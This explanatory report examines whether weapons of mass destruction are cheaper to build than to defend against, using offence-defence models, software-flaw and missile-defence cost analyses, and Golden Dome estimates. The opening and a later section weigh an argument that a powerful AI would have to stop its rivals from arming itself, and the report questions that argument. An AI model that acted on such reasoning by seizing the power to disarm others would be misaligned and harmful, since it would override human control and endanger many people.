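# Why weapons of mass destruction cost less than defence against them, and whether a powerful AI could keep pace

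## The claim that attack is cheaper than defence, and how it is measured

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Governments treat them separately from guns, tanks and ordinary bombs because a single use may harm so many people. Defences against them include missile interceptors, vaccines, protective masks, filtered indoor air and detectors at ports. Many writers on security hold that a state, or even a small group, could build the means to kill many people for a fraction of the cost of protecting them.

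Some writers infer from this claim about cost that even a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could not keep itself or anyone else safe by investing steadily in defence, because possible adversaries could undo each investment for less. They conclude that the AI would have to stop those adversaries from arming. The claim about cost and the claim about AI need separate tests, because even if WMD are far cheaper than defence against them, a powerful AI might still keep up if it commanded enough of the world's resources or could discourage an attack that it could not block.

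### Definitions from the study of war

Since the 1970s, scholars of international relations have argued about the relative cost of attack and defence, which they call the offence-defence balance. Their subject was conquest, or how hard it is for an army to take another country's land. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with the founding article, which combined two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack it. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. Most later authors kept the first question and treated the second as a separate matter. The separation is useful for WMD too, because a country may find defence ruinously expensive and still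 gain nothing by striking first, for instance if its rival's weapons would survive the attack.

In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance between attack and defence as a ratio of costs. An attacker that needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender with $1 million of them faces a balance of 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divided the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the 1995 definition assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so if $3 million is just enough against $1 million, $6 million must be just enough against $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's version ties the ratio to a particular level of defensive spending, so it can change as the defender spends more. If it does change, nobody can apply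 a ratio found at small budgets to large ones, which a forecast about a rich and powerful defender would have to do.

Both definitions also treat success as certain and all-or-nothing. That suits the capture of a province better than an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, where harm comes in degrees and depends partly on luck. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore use contest success functions, formulas that give the attacker's expected success based on each side's investment. They also note that "investment" can mean dollars, military capability or a side's total sacrifice. For a clandestine group, money may be a smaller part of that sacrifice than the risk of arrest or the years of skilled work.

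Lynn-Jones puts the attacker's spending first in the ratio, so his 3:1 favours the defender, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's spending first, so a larger number means an easier attack. Here, the offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to reach a stated goal, compared with what the defender must spend to prevent it. A contest is offence-dominant when the attacker can succeed while spending much less than the defender. This definition is stricter than that of Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, who thought that conquest is almost never easier than defence and so called a situation "offense dominant" when attack was merely easier than usual. A historical period can therefore be offence-dominant in his sense without supporting the claim that WMD cost less than defence against them.

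Any such ratio depends on more than the weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe define each balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) similarly advised his colleagues to stop looking for "the" balance, since the balance may differ between the world, a region and a particular pair of states.

In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda assess Taiwan's use of drones in its defence against China with four indicators drawn from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, optimality and the way each side employs its forces. They argue that drones can help Taiwan by adding to an attacker's losses and complicating its logistics, provided Taiwan buys them cheaply, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine. Cheap drones might instead favour the attacker if China's goal were to wreck power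 stations. A defender that shared a land border with its attacker would also lack the protection that the strait gives Taiwan.

Lynn-Jones collects the objections to this whole body of theory. Critics argue that weapons do not divide neatly into offensive and defensive ones, and that leaders misjudge or manipulate the balance. Van Evera's definition of the balance includes technology, doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy. His critics reply that nobody could measure such a thing, and that his main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, is nearly true by definition. Much of this criticism is aimed at a theory of why wars start, and the claim about the cost of WMD does not depend on that theory. But the complaint about measurement still applies, because a figure for "the cost of defence" means little until its author has named the attacker, the attacker's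 goal and the standard of protection.

### Three comparisons of cost

People who say attack is cheaper than defence may be comparing the two sides' total programme costs, their costs for one more unit, or the cost of an attack with the damage it does. These comparisons can give different results, as a hypothetical example shows.

Country A spends $2 billion on laboratories, test sites and a factory, and ends up with ten weapons. Each further weapon costs $10 million. Country B spends $1 billion on a defence that can stop ten weapons, and $40 million more for each additional weapon it wants to be able to stop. A weapon that gets through does $5 billion of damage.

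| Comparison | Attack | Set against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total programme cost, ten weapons | $2 billion | $1 billion for defence | Defence costs half as much |
| Cost of one more unit | $10 million | $40 million for defence | Defence costs four times as much |
| Cost of one more weapon and its damage | $10 million | $5 billion of damage | Damage is 500 times the cost |

The middle row gives the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost of cancelling one more unit of attack divided by the attacker's cost of adding it. Here the ratio is 4, so each further weapon costs B four times as much to cancel as it costs A to add. By the time A has added 34 weapons, B has spent more in total than A, and after 100 the totals are $3 billion for A and $5 billion for B. Comparing the two budgets would therefore make defence look cheap early in the race and expensive later, even though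 neither side's technology had changed.

A defender can keep pace if its budget is at least the attacker's budget multiplied by the cost-exchange ratio. At a ratio of 4, if A can afford $500 million of new weapons a year, B needs $2 billion a year to cancel them, which a country with $3 billion to spare can sustain for as long as the ratio holds. Against several independent attackers, the defender has to multiply their combined spending by the ratio. Showing that a powerful AI could not keep pace therefore requires an estimate of relative resources as well as a ratio.

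Measuring damage gives the most striking number but has the least to do with whether defence is affordable. The factor of 500 would be the same whether B could stop the weapon for a dollar or could not stop it at any price. Damage does affect whether defence is worth buying, and in this example it clearly is, because B pays $40 million to avert a loss of $5 billion.

Comparing actual spending on defence and attack overstates the cost of defending against a particular attacker. A state's defensive budget usually covers many possible attackers and often serves other purposes (disease surveillance is also useful in a natural epidemic), while an attacker's programme may have a single aim.

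Comparing prices is misleading in a similar way. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analysts saw a sign that defence had regained the advantage, because anti-tank missiles that cost about $20,000 could destroy tanks worth half a million dollars. Closer study of the war did not settle whether it had. A cost-exchange ratio would have to include more than the prices of a missile and a tank. It would also have to count the crews, the missiles that miss and everything else it takes to stop one more tank.

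### How WMD differ from conquest

An invader has to take ground and hold it. The defender fights from cover, and the invader's supply lines grow longer as it advances. The invader must also leave troops behind to control a hostile population. An attacker that only wants to kill or destroy avoids most of these difficulties because it does not need to stay. Much of Van Evera's argument that conquest is harder than defence therefore does not apply to such an attacker.

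Defence against WMD also has to meet a higher standard than conventional defence where one successful attack is enough. An army that stops 95 per cent of an invader's tanks has won. But if a defence stops each attempted WMD attack with a probability of 95 per cent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the defence would have to stop each attempt with a probability of about 99.7 per cent, and the last few points of reliability may be the most expensive. An imperfect defence may still stop a state that wants to disarm a rival or destroy a whole society, because that takes many successes. Attempts are also not always independent, since a failed one can expose the people behind it.

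The cost of defence also depends on the number of targets. Gaps in a defence matter even in wars of conquest. The Maginot Line, France's belt of fortifications, did not extend along the Belgian frontier, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that cost was a significant factor in the French decision to leave the line short. An invader has to cross a border, but an attacker with a WMD might choose among a hundred cities. If protection costs $10 million for each city, the defender pays $1 billion to guard against an attack on one of them. This disadvantage is largest for defences fixed to a place. A vaccine protects people wherever they go, so its cost depends much less on the number of possible targets.

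### Denial, deterrence and prevention

The claim that attack is cheaper than defence is about denial, which means making an attack fail or do little harm, as interceptors, vaccines and clean indoor air are meant to do. Deterrence and prevention are other routes to safety. Deterrence discourages an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. Prevention stops others from getting a weapon, through controls on materials and knowledge, inspection, agreement or force.

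Nuclear weapons show that security can cost far less than denial. By the late 1970s strategists generally agreed that no defence could protect a country against a large nuclear attack. Yet the United States at that time spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself, and either superpower could keep its retaliatory force safe for much less than the other would have had to spend to threaten it. Deterrence has its own requirements, above all an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. Where those requirements are met, the high cost of denial does not by itself leave a country exposed. Anyone who argues from that cost that rivals must be stopped from arming therefore also needs a reason to think that deterrence would fail.

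Prevention may become both more tempting and more difficult as denial becomes more expensive. Van Evera argues that when conquest is easy, the case for preventive war looks stronger, while agreements become harder to reach because a small violation can bring a large advantage, so states demand closer verification just when they have more reason to be secretive. He was writing about territory, so applying his argument to WMD is an analogy, but the reasoning about small violations fits a hidden weapons programme fairly well. The political scientist James Fearon has argued the opposite, that easy conquest should make governments more cautious because war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers in history have reasoned that way. Nuclear deterrence is arguably a large exception.

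### Whose defence

The claim about AI is unclear about who needs protecting. This matters because the balance between attack and defence depends on the goal, the targets and the opponents, which all change with who is being protected.

If an AI were protecting itself, some number of running copies would have to survive, along with the hardware and electricity they need. A pathogen or nerve agent harms people but not processors, so it would threaten the AI only through the workers who maintain it, for as long as it needed them. A nuclear explosion would destroy both machines and people. If the AI could keep working copies in many places, an attacker would have to find all of them, and would lose the advantage of needing to succeed only once.

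None of this helps if the AI is protecting people, because people have no spare copies, they live in known places, and every death counts as a failure. The cost of denial matters most here because the standard is so high. It also matters whether the AI must protect everyone or only a population that it can vaccinate, shelter or move.

A third possibility is a state or coalition that leads in AI and uses it for its own defence. This case is the closest to the pairs of opponents that Jervis and his successors had in mind. Such a defender has territory, allies and other demands on its budget, and it can threaten retaliation as states ordinarily do. Its rivals would probably have AI too. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect progress in AI and robotics to act much like an increase in investment, allowing states to deploy more weapons platforms and discover more software vulnerabilities. They argue that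 the consequences for security will depend largely on whether growth in investment favours the attacker or the defender.

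## Formal models of spending by attackers and defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled how the balance between attacker and defender changes as both spend more. In two very different kinds of conflict, they found that extra spending first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. If defence against WMD followed the same pattern, its high cost at today's budgets would be a poor guide to how a much richer defender would fare. The pattern depends on conditions that some weapons and defences meet better than others.

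### Two metrics of the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe write the contest success function as F(A, D), the success an attacker who invests A can expect against a defender who invests D. Success might mean the number of missiles that hit, the area of land captured or the probability of a breach.

They derive two metrics from this function. Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect a desired result. If the defender has spent $10 million and the attacker needs $2 million to expect one break-in, the ratio is 5. Success-from-a-ratio is the attacker's expected success for given budgets, for instance when both sides spend the same amount.

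Either metric can rise or fall as the defender's investment grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call a rise "offensive scaling", because it favours the attacker, and a fall "defensive scaling". In "offensive-then-defensive scaling", the metric rises at low levels of investment and falls at high ones.

Not every contest success function allows for such changes. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of games about dividing resources between contests, describes the Tullock function as perhaps the most studied. It gives a player who invests x against a rival's y a share of x/(x + y), so an attacker who spends 2 against 6 gets a quarter of the prize, as does one who spends 200 against 600. The survey recommends the function for modelling cybersecurity investment, among other problems. But using it assumes that the shares stay the same when both sides' spending grows in proportion, which is the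 point in dispute when the defender might become very rich.

### Gaps in a border

Garfinkel and Dafoe's first model describes a ground invasion in which the attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender does not know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can to capacity. Defending troops benefit from cover, so the attacker needs more troops than the defender at any point where it hopes to break through.

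Their illustration has ten points, and at most one unit of force can usefully fight at each. The attacker needs a local advantage of two to one. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to a point where the defender has a tenth of a unit, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With four each, 0.8 units get through. With five each, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit that can attack there.

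The early growth reflects what Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation, in which larger armies let the attacker mass troops where the defender's coverage is thin. The later decline reflects defensive saturation, because space is finite and larger armies eventually leave no thin places. They cite a far more detailed model of ground combat, with several dozen parameters, that produces the same rise and fall. They also suggest that with much larger armies on both sides in 1944, Germany could have defended every landing site in France that it thought plausible, while with much smaller ones the Allies might have been too weak to achieve anything once ashore.

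### The software-flaw model

The same pattern appears in the search for flaws in software, where there is no front line and neither side has to move. An attacker who finds a flaw that the defender has missed can exploit it. If both find it, the defender repairs it and the attacker gains nothing. The software contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The number of usable flaws that the attacker can expect is then

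S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has not found. Suppose there are ten flaws and each side puts in two units of effort. The attacker finds two flaws, and the chance that the defender missed any given one is 80 per cent, so the expected number of usable flaws is 1.6. The table repeats the calculation for greater efforts and adds two quantities that follow from the same formula.

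| Effort by each side | Usable flaws the attacker expects | Effort the attacker would need to expect one | Cost-exchange ratio for a small increase in attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | No effort is enough | 0 |

The ratio-for-success is the defender's effort divided by the effort the attacker needs. It is 1.6 at two units of defence, 2.5 at five and 1.6 again at eight. At nine units, the attacker would have to find all ten flaws to expect one usable flaw, and the ratio falls to 0.9. Beyond nine units, no budget is large enough for the attacker to expect one.

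In the example of Countries A and B, the cost-exchange ratio stayed at 4 however many weapons A built. In the last column here, it starts at 4, so the defender must add four units of effort to offset each unit the attacker adds. By the time both sides are making eight units of effort, the defender needs to add only a quarter of a unit. An analyst who measured the ratio early and assumed it would not change would wrongly conclude that the defender could never catch up. Once the defender has found all ten flaws, the attacker's budget no longer matters, because the defender has no more flaws to find.

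### When the assumptions fail

The table's results favour the defender only when there are few flaws relative to the defender's effort. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side puts in five units of effort, the attacker can still use an average of 4.975 of the five it finds, so the defender's work achieves almost nothing. Equal spending starts to favour the defender only once each side can find half the flaws, which would take 500 units. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that real software has roughly this many flaws relative to effort, because defenders are unlikely to find the same flaws as attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the most sophisticated study of rediscovery they know of supports him, though not conclusively. Their model's results differ from his conclusion only at high levels of effort.

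The model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the period. In practice programmers keep writing code, so a defender who has found every flaw may soon have to search again. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect the defender to gain the long-run advantage only if discovery outpaces the appearance of new flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this situation as a queue in which open flaws attract a growing number of attackers until somebody repairs them. In its numerical example, attackers and defenders improve their AI capabilities by the same factor. The defender's capacity to repair flaws keeps up with the growth in attackers, but its capacity to discover them does not, so the defender still falls behind.

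Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides find flaws independently. They show that any overlap in the flaws found would help the defender, and they think automated tools may well increase this overlap, since similar tools may find similar flaws. In the extreme case where equal efforts always find the same flaws, the attacker gains nothing at any level of spending.

An attacker may search for the defender's weak points. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which the attacker aims its AI investment at whatever defences are in place, so each unit of defensive AI achieves less as the attacker adapts. Defenders can reduce this loss by attacking their own systems first, but the paper argues that they cannot eliminate it, because they must develop a fix for every weakness they find that is safe to apply while the system keeps running.

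In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the tenth flaw takes no more effort to find than the first. They report that diminishing returns leave the basic pattern intact. The attacker's expected number of usable flaws does still rise and then fall, but it no longer reaches zero. Suppose each unit of effort turns up one of the ten flaws at random, so that searchers often find the same one twice. If the attacker and defender each put in ten units, the attacker can still expect 2.3 usable flaws, and at 30 units each it can expect 0.4. That remainder would hardly matter to a company that can survive an occasional break-in, but it would matter a great deal where a single successful attack is a catastrophe.

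Timing also matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a conflict as a single round, in which a flaw that both sides find is harmless even if the attacker found it first. They suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but have not studied this in depth. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search for one flaw as a race in which each side takes a random time to find it, at an average rate set by its investment. The attacker's chance of finding the flaw first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the Tullock function again. If both sides double their rates, they find the flaw sooner on average, but each side's chance of finding it first stays the same. To benefit from saturation, a defender therefore has to remove flaws before attackers start looking, for instance by testing software before its release.

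### Plugging holes and watching them

When attackers and defenders both get better at finding vulnerabilities, the defender benefits if it can fix them permanently, because they eventually run out. The attacker benefits if the defender can only guard vulnerabilities, and can guard only a few, because each additional one that both sides find is another the attacker can use.

The difference can be large in the software-flaw model. Suppose the defender can watch no more than three of the ten flaws, however many it finds. At equal efforts of 2, 5, 8 and 10 units, the attacker now expects 1.6, 3.5, 5.6 and 7 usable flaws. The number no longer declines at higher levels of effort, even though the defender is as good at searching as before.

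Real defences often lie somewhere between the two. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a forum post from 2026, expects AI to make software much more secure in the long run but warns of a rough transition. Publishing a repair also reveals the flaw, so users who do not install it at once become easier targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on organisations that lag behind in security, and warns that substituting AI for human labour could allow far more attacks. A result about equal growth on both sides does not apply to an organisation that does not increase its own spending.

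In inspection, too, who gains from better analysis depends on what the inspector can test. Better analysis tends to help an inspector who can test the property that matters, such as whether a container is radioactive, because no fake can pass a perfect test. But if the inspector can judge only appearances, such as whether a document looks genuine, it may help the forger, who can run the same test on each fake and discard those that fail.

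### Missiles, drones and layers of defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise from their two models to any conflict in which an attacker can choose between several routes. They give four conditions that together guarantee offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- Local defence superiority: an attack along a route achieves almost nothing if the defender has given that route the fullest possible protection.
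- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can give every route the fullest possible protection.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to achieve something on at least one route, because it has committed much more there than the defender has.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails on every route, and achieves something if it succeeds on any.

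Gap exploitation and aggregative success together ensure that the attacker gains at first. Aggregative success and the other conditions ensure that the attacker eventually loses what it gained. Together, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict that fails one of them might still show the same pattern.

In their view, missile defence probably fails the condition of saturation. They consider a warship that relies on interceptor missiles, and use a standard formula for the expected number of hits:

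S = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attacking missiles and D the number of interceptors, which the defender divides equally among the missiles. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If P is 80 per cent, Q is 100 per cent and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, 4 per cent of the missiles get through on average, giving 0.4 hits from ten missiles and 4 from a hundred. Doubling both arsenals therefore doubles the expected number of hits.

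To hold the damage steady, the defender's arsenal has to grow faster than the attacker's. In this example, keeping the expected number of hits at 0.4 takes 20 interceptors against 10 missiles, 150 against 50 and 1,000 against 250. From the first case to the last, the attacker's arsenal grows 25-fold and the defender's 50-fold, without counting any difference in price between a missile and an interceptor. The defender could avoid this only by filling the air around the ship so completely that nothing could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because interceptors would get in each other's way or destroy one another, and a ship can carry only so many.

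Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible for a swarm of defensive drones. Drones can coordinate their movements, hover in a chosen space and take on several attackers in turn, whereas an interceptor has one chance. But they call offensive-then-defensive scaling "plausible but far from certain" in this case. Their argument also applies only where other drones are the main defence against a swarm.

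Interceptors are a consumable defence, since each attack uses some up. A reusable defence, once built, works against many attacks, so its cost can scale very differently with their number. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a computer network with n layers of protection, each of which fails against a given attack with probability p. If the layers fail independently, an attack gets through all of them with probability pⁿ, and the chance of at least one breach in N independent attacks is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N. Ten layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time keep the risk from five attackers to about one in a thousand. By the same formula, 27 such layers would keep it that low against five million.

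Each extra layer of network defence cuts the number of successful attacks by a constant factor, just as each extra interceptor does for missiles. But a warship needs that extra interceptor for every incoming missile, while a network's owner adds a layer once and it screens every attack. Because the layer is reusable, a small increase in network defence can offset a huge increase in attack.

Lohn's result is weaker against attackers who learn. If a layer stays broken once breached, the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to the number of layers, and the defender has to detect the intruder before the last layer fails. With 15 layers that each take 20 attempts to break, and a 5 per cent chance of detection at each attempt, the risk that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is still below 5 per cent. Doubling either the number of layers or the chance of detection reduces that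 risk to about one in a hundred million. Lohn assumes that attackers do not share what they learn and that the defender restores every broken layer after each detection. The formulas also depend on the layers failing independently. If one mistake disables several layers at once, adding more of the same kind gives much less protection.

### Applying the conditions to biological defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave the analysis of attacks with pathogens to future work. This report applies their conditions to such attacks below, relying on reasoning rather than data. The result depends heavily on whether an attacker's "routes" are the different pathogens it might use or the places and people it might reach.

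Biological defence only partly meets the condition of local defence superiority, which requires approximately zero harm. Advance vaccination can keep an outbreak of a particular disease small, and filtered air can lower the dose people breathe in, but neither reliably reduces each person's risk to zero. Whether biological defence meets the condition therefore depends on how much harm the defender will accept.

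Defensive saturation looks unlikely if the defender prepares for one pathogen at a time. The list of possible pathogens is long and can grow, much as software can keep acquiring new flaws. If the defender has identified a pathogen but has no vaccine for it, they can monitor for it but remain vulnerable. People and buildings, however, are limited in number and change slowly, so protection that works against any airborne pathogen could in principle cover all of them, and it would be reusable. Saturation is therefore more plausible for broad defences than for specific ones, though the model gives no indication of what it would cost.

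Gap exploitation plainly applies at present, because no country protects all its people against every pathogen.

Contagion complicates aggregative success. Total harm from a disease that does not spread from person to person is close to the sum of the harm in each place. With a contagious disease, a failure in one place can lead to many others, so leaks that look negligible individually may not be negligible together. But contagion also means the defender may not need to protect everyone, an advantage that has no counterpart at a border. If each case would otherwise infect three more people, measures that block more than two thirds of transmission make the outbreak shrink.

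On this reading, spending on defences against particular pathogens could keep favouring the attacker indefinitely, while spending on broad defences might eventually favour the defender. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds a similar view, quoted in the first essay of a 2026 series in The Course Correct on misconceptions about the offence-defence balance. He sees "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" but thinks technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence.

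### When both sides can attack

So far one side has attacked and the other has defended, but rival states, or an AI considering whether to disarm its rivals, could do either. The same essay in The Course Correct argues that two such opponents have two balances between them, one for each attacker, and multiplies these to get a "compound" balance. In its example, one country must spend 3 to attack for every 1 that its rival spends on defence (3:1), while the rival spends only 1 to attack for every 6 that the first country needs for defence (1:6). The compound balance is 3:1 × 1:6 = 1:2, and the essay concludes that both countries have reason to prefer attack, even the first, whose rival is expensive to invade.

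That conclusion needs an extra assumption. The product is 1:2 whatever the absolute sums, but attack is cheaper than defence for both countries only if the rival's attack costs between half and all of what its defence costs. Suppose the rival's defence costs $1 billion and its attack $10 billion. The first country would then pay $3 billion to attack and $60 billion to defend, so attack would be cheaper for it, but defence would be cheaper for the rival. The compound balance still indicates whether attack is cheap across the pair, but not what each country will choose.

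The essay's more useful lesson is that improving one balance may leave another unchanged or make it worse. If the first country builds fortifications that raise its balance as a defender from 1:6 to 1:1, the compound balance with its rival becomes 3:1. But if a third country has contagious biological weapons that it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, the new walls remove that fear and make a biological attack more attractive. The same reasoning applies to an AI that decides to stop its rivals from arming. It would then be the attacker, but the low cost of attacking with WMD would not make it cheap to find and disable their weapons.

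Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that cheap attack does not always leave states worse off. They model two identical states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. Arms have no value except in war, so all spending on them is a loss. In peace, the states equally divide whatever they disagree about. In war, the loser is eliminated, while the winner takes everything, bears the costs of the war and never needs to arm again.

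When defence has a large advantage, a few arms are enough to deter an attack, and both states prosper. As attack becomes easier, each state must arm more heavily to keep the peace, so welfare falls. Eventually peace breaks down. Beyond that point, a further advantage to the attacker raises welfare again, because wars become shorter and more decisive and states arm less. They arm less because an extra weapon adds most to the chance of victory when attacker and defender are evenly matched, and adds little when striking first nearly settles the outcome. Welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage and lowest when attack has an intermediate one.

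Bressler and colleagues support the argument with cases such as the unification of Japan, where new military methods ended more than a century of civil war. They also caution that leaders have often expected a quick victory and got years of attrition, as Austria-Hungary did when it invaded Serbia in 1914. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* was still a preprint in October 2024 and had not been peer reviewed.

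The recovery in welfare probably does not apply to WMD. It depends on quick wars being less destructive and on the victor taking over the loser's resources. But a nuclear war could be both very quick and very destructive, and a group that releases a pathogen does not take over its victims' resources. The claim that deterrence becomes more expensive as attack gets easier applies better to WMD, but only when opponents arm against each other and a threat can deter them.

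### From conditions to costs

All these models measure investment in abstract units. To place a real contest in the table for software flaws, an analyst would need to know how many gaps exist, what it costs to close one and how fast new ones open. Those values can only come from evidence about actual weapons and defences. Without it, two people who accept every equation could still disagree about whether a defender with a trillion dollars is near saturation.

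Defenders can also change their behaviour in ways that a simple cost estimate leaves out. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* uses oil as an example. If the price rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker who can switch to vegetable oil at $150 does not pay the full increase. Similarly, the cost of defending a fixed way of life is an upper limit on the defender's total cost, including the inconvenience of any change. Attackers can also switch methods, so the limit holds only for the attack assumed in the estimate.

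New kinds of weapon are even harder to model. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, distinguish quantitative change, such as the race between Britain and Germany to build more battleships, from qualitative change, such as the introduction of the dreadnought that started the race. They claim some predictive power only for quantitative change, because armies learn how to use a new kind of weapon partly by trial and error. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had already shifted the balance far towards defence.

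## Nuclear weapons and the cost of missile defence

The claim that attack costs less than defence is best documented for nuclear missiles, because the United States has been trying to build a defence against them since the 1950s. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, puts American spending on this effort since 1957 at more than $400 billion in 2020 dollars. The panel concludes that nobody has yet shown any of these systems to be effective against a realistic attack with intercontinental missiles.

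The latest attempt is Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. Its most disputed part is a fleet of armed satellites that would destroy missiles within minutes of launch.

### The 2026 budget study

The Defense Department has not published a design for Golden Dome, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a non-partisan agency that advises the US Congress, based its own design on Trump's order. In *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), it estimates that this system would cost about $1.2 trillion to develop, deploy and operate for 20 years.

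About 60 per cent of Golden Dome's $1.2 trillion cost would go on armed satellites. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that a fleet of 7,800 would cost $743 billion over 20 years and could engage ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years, because the thin air at its altitude slowly drags it down. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for the full 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites.

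The rest of the money would buy tracking satellites and ground-based interceptors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists three sites with 60 long-range interceptors each, four sites with 48 smaller ones each, and 35 regional sites. CBO expects the system to cope with an attack by North Korea or a small attack by Russia or China, but a full-scale attack by either of the latter two would overwhelm it.

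### Why ten missiles need thousands of satellites

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. During this boost phase, the missile is easy to see and has not yet released its warheads. A space-based interceptor has to orbit low to be close enough to reach it in time, but a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and spends nearly all of that time out of range of the launch site. To take two shots at each of ten missiles, the defender needs 20 satellites in range at every moment. CBO's design uses 7,800 satellites to achieve this, so only one in 390 is in range when the attack comes.

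Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, show what drives this number. An interceptor's reach, R, is its speed multiplied by the time it has to fly, which is the missile's burn time minus the time the defender takes to detect the launch and decide to fire. Leaving out refinements, the number of satellites needed for each missile is the area over which the satellites travel divided by the area that one of them can reach:

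N = 4 × E² × sin L / R²

E is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and L is the highest latitude the satellites must cover. If North Korea's missiles burned for 100 seconds, the defender took 30 seconds to fire, and interceptors flew at 4 km a second, R would be 280 km and N would be about 1,400. Stopping four missiles launched together would take about 5,600 satellites, which agrees with Stein and colleagues' figure of over 5,000 for this case.

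Because the formula squares the reach, halving the time available quadruples the number of satellites needed, and an attacker can shorten that time considerably by building missiles that burn out sooner. North Korea's older Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel for 289 seconds, while its newer Hwasong-18 burns solid fuel for about 170. With 30 seconds allowed for a decision, the American Physical Society panel estimates that stopping ten missiles would take about 5,500 interceptors for the older type and 36,000 for the newer. Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would need to weigh only 5 per cent more than an ordinary one. By the formula above, again allowing 30 seconds for a decision, cutting the burn from 289 seconds to 100 multiplies the number of satellites needed by nearly 14.

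Cheaper rockets will not close the gap between the cost of defence and the cost of attack. They have already made defence less expensive. According to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome's need for more SBIs may moot savings* (2025), CBO found that lower launch prices alone could cut the cost of older designs by 30 to 40 per cent. But the 2026 estimate already assumes a launch price below today's, and at that price launches make up less than 5 per cent of the cost of the space layer. Almost all the remaining cost is in the satellites.

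### The cost of one more missile

Dividing $743 billion by ten gives about $74 billion for each missile that the space layer can engage at once. For the attacker's cost, the American Physical Society panel uses about $20 million a missile, based on the Minuteman III, an intercontinental missile that the United States has deployed since the 1970s. Its planned replacement, Sentinel, costs far more. In January 2024 the US Air Force put the average cost at about $162 million in 2020 dollars, including a share of development, and later estimates were higher. The defender pays about 370 times as much as the attacker if a missile costs $200 million, and about 3,700 times as much if it costs $20 million.

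Strictly, the cost-exchange ratio applies to the next missile rather than the average one. Here the ratio is similar for both, because the fleet has to grow in proportion to the number of missiles it must engage at once. The physicists estimate that, with no time allowed for a decision, defending against the Hwasong-15 would take 400 interceptors for one missile, 1,600 for four and 4,000 for ten. In CBO's design, an eleventh missile would require another 780 satellites in orbit, or about 3,000 over 20 years. At $22 million each, those 3,000 satellites would cost $66 billion.

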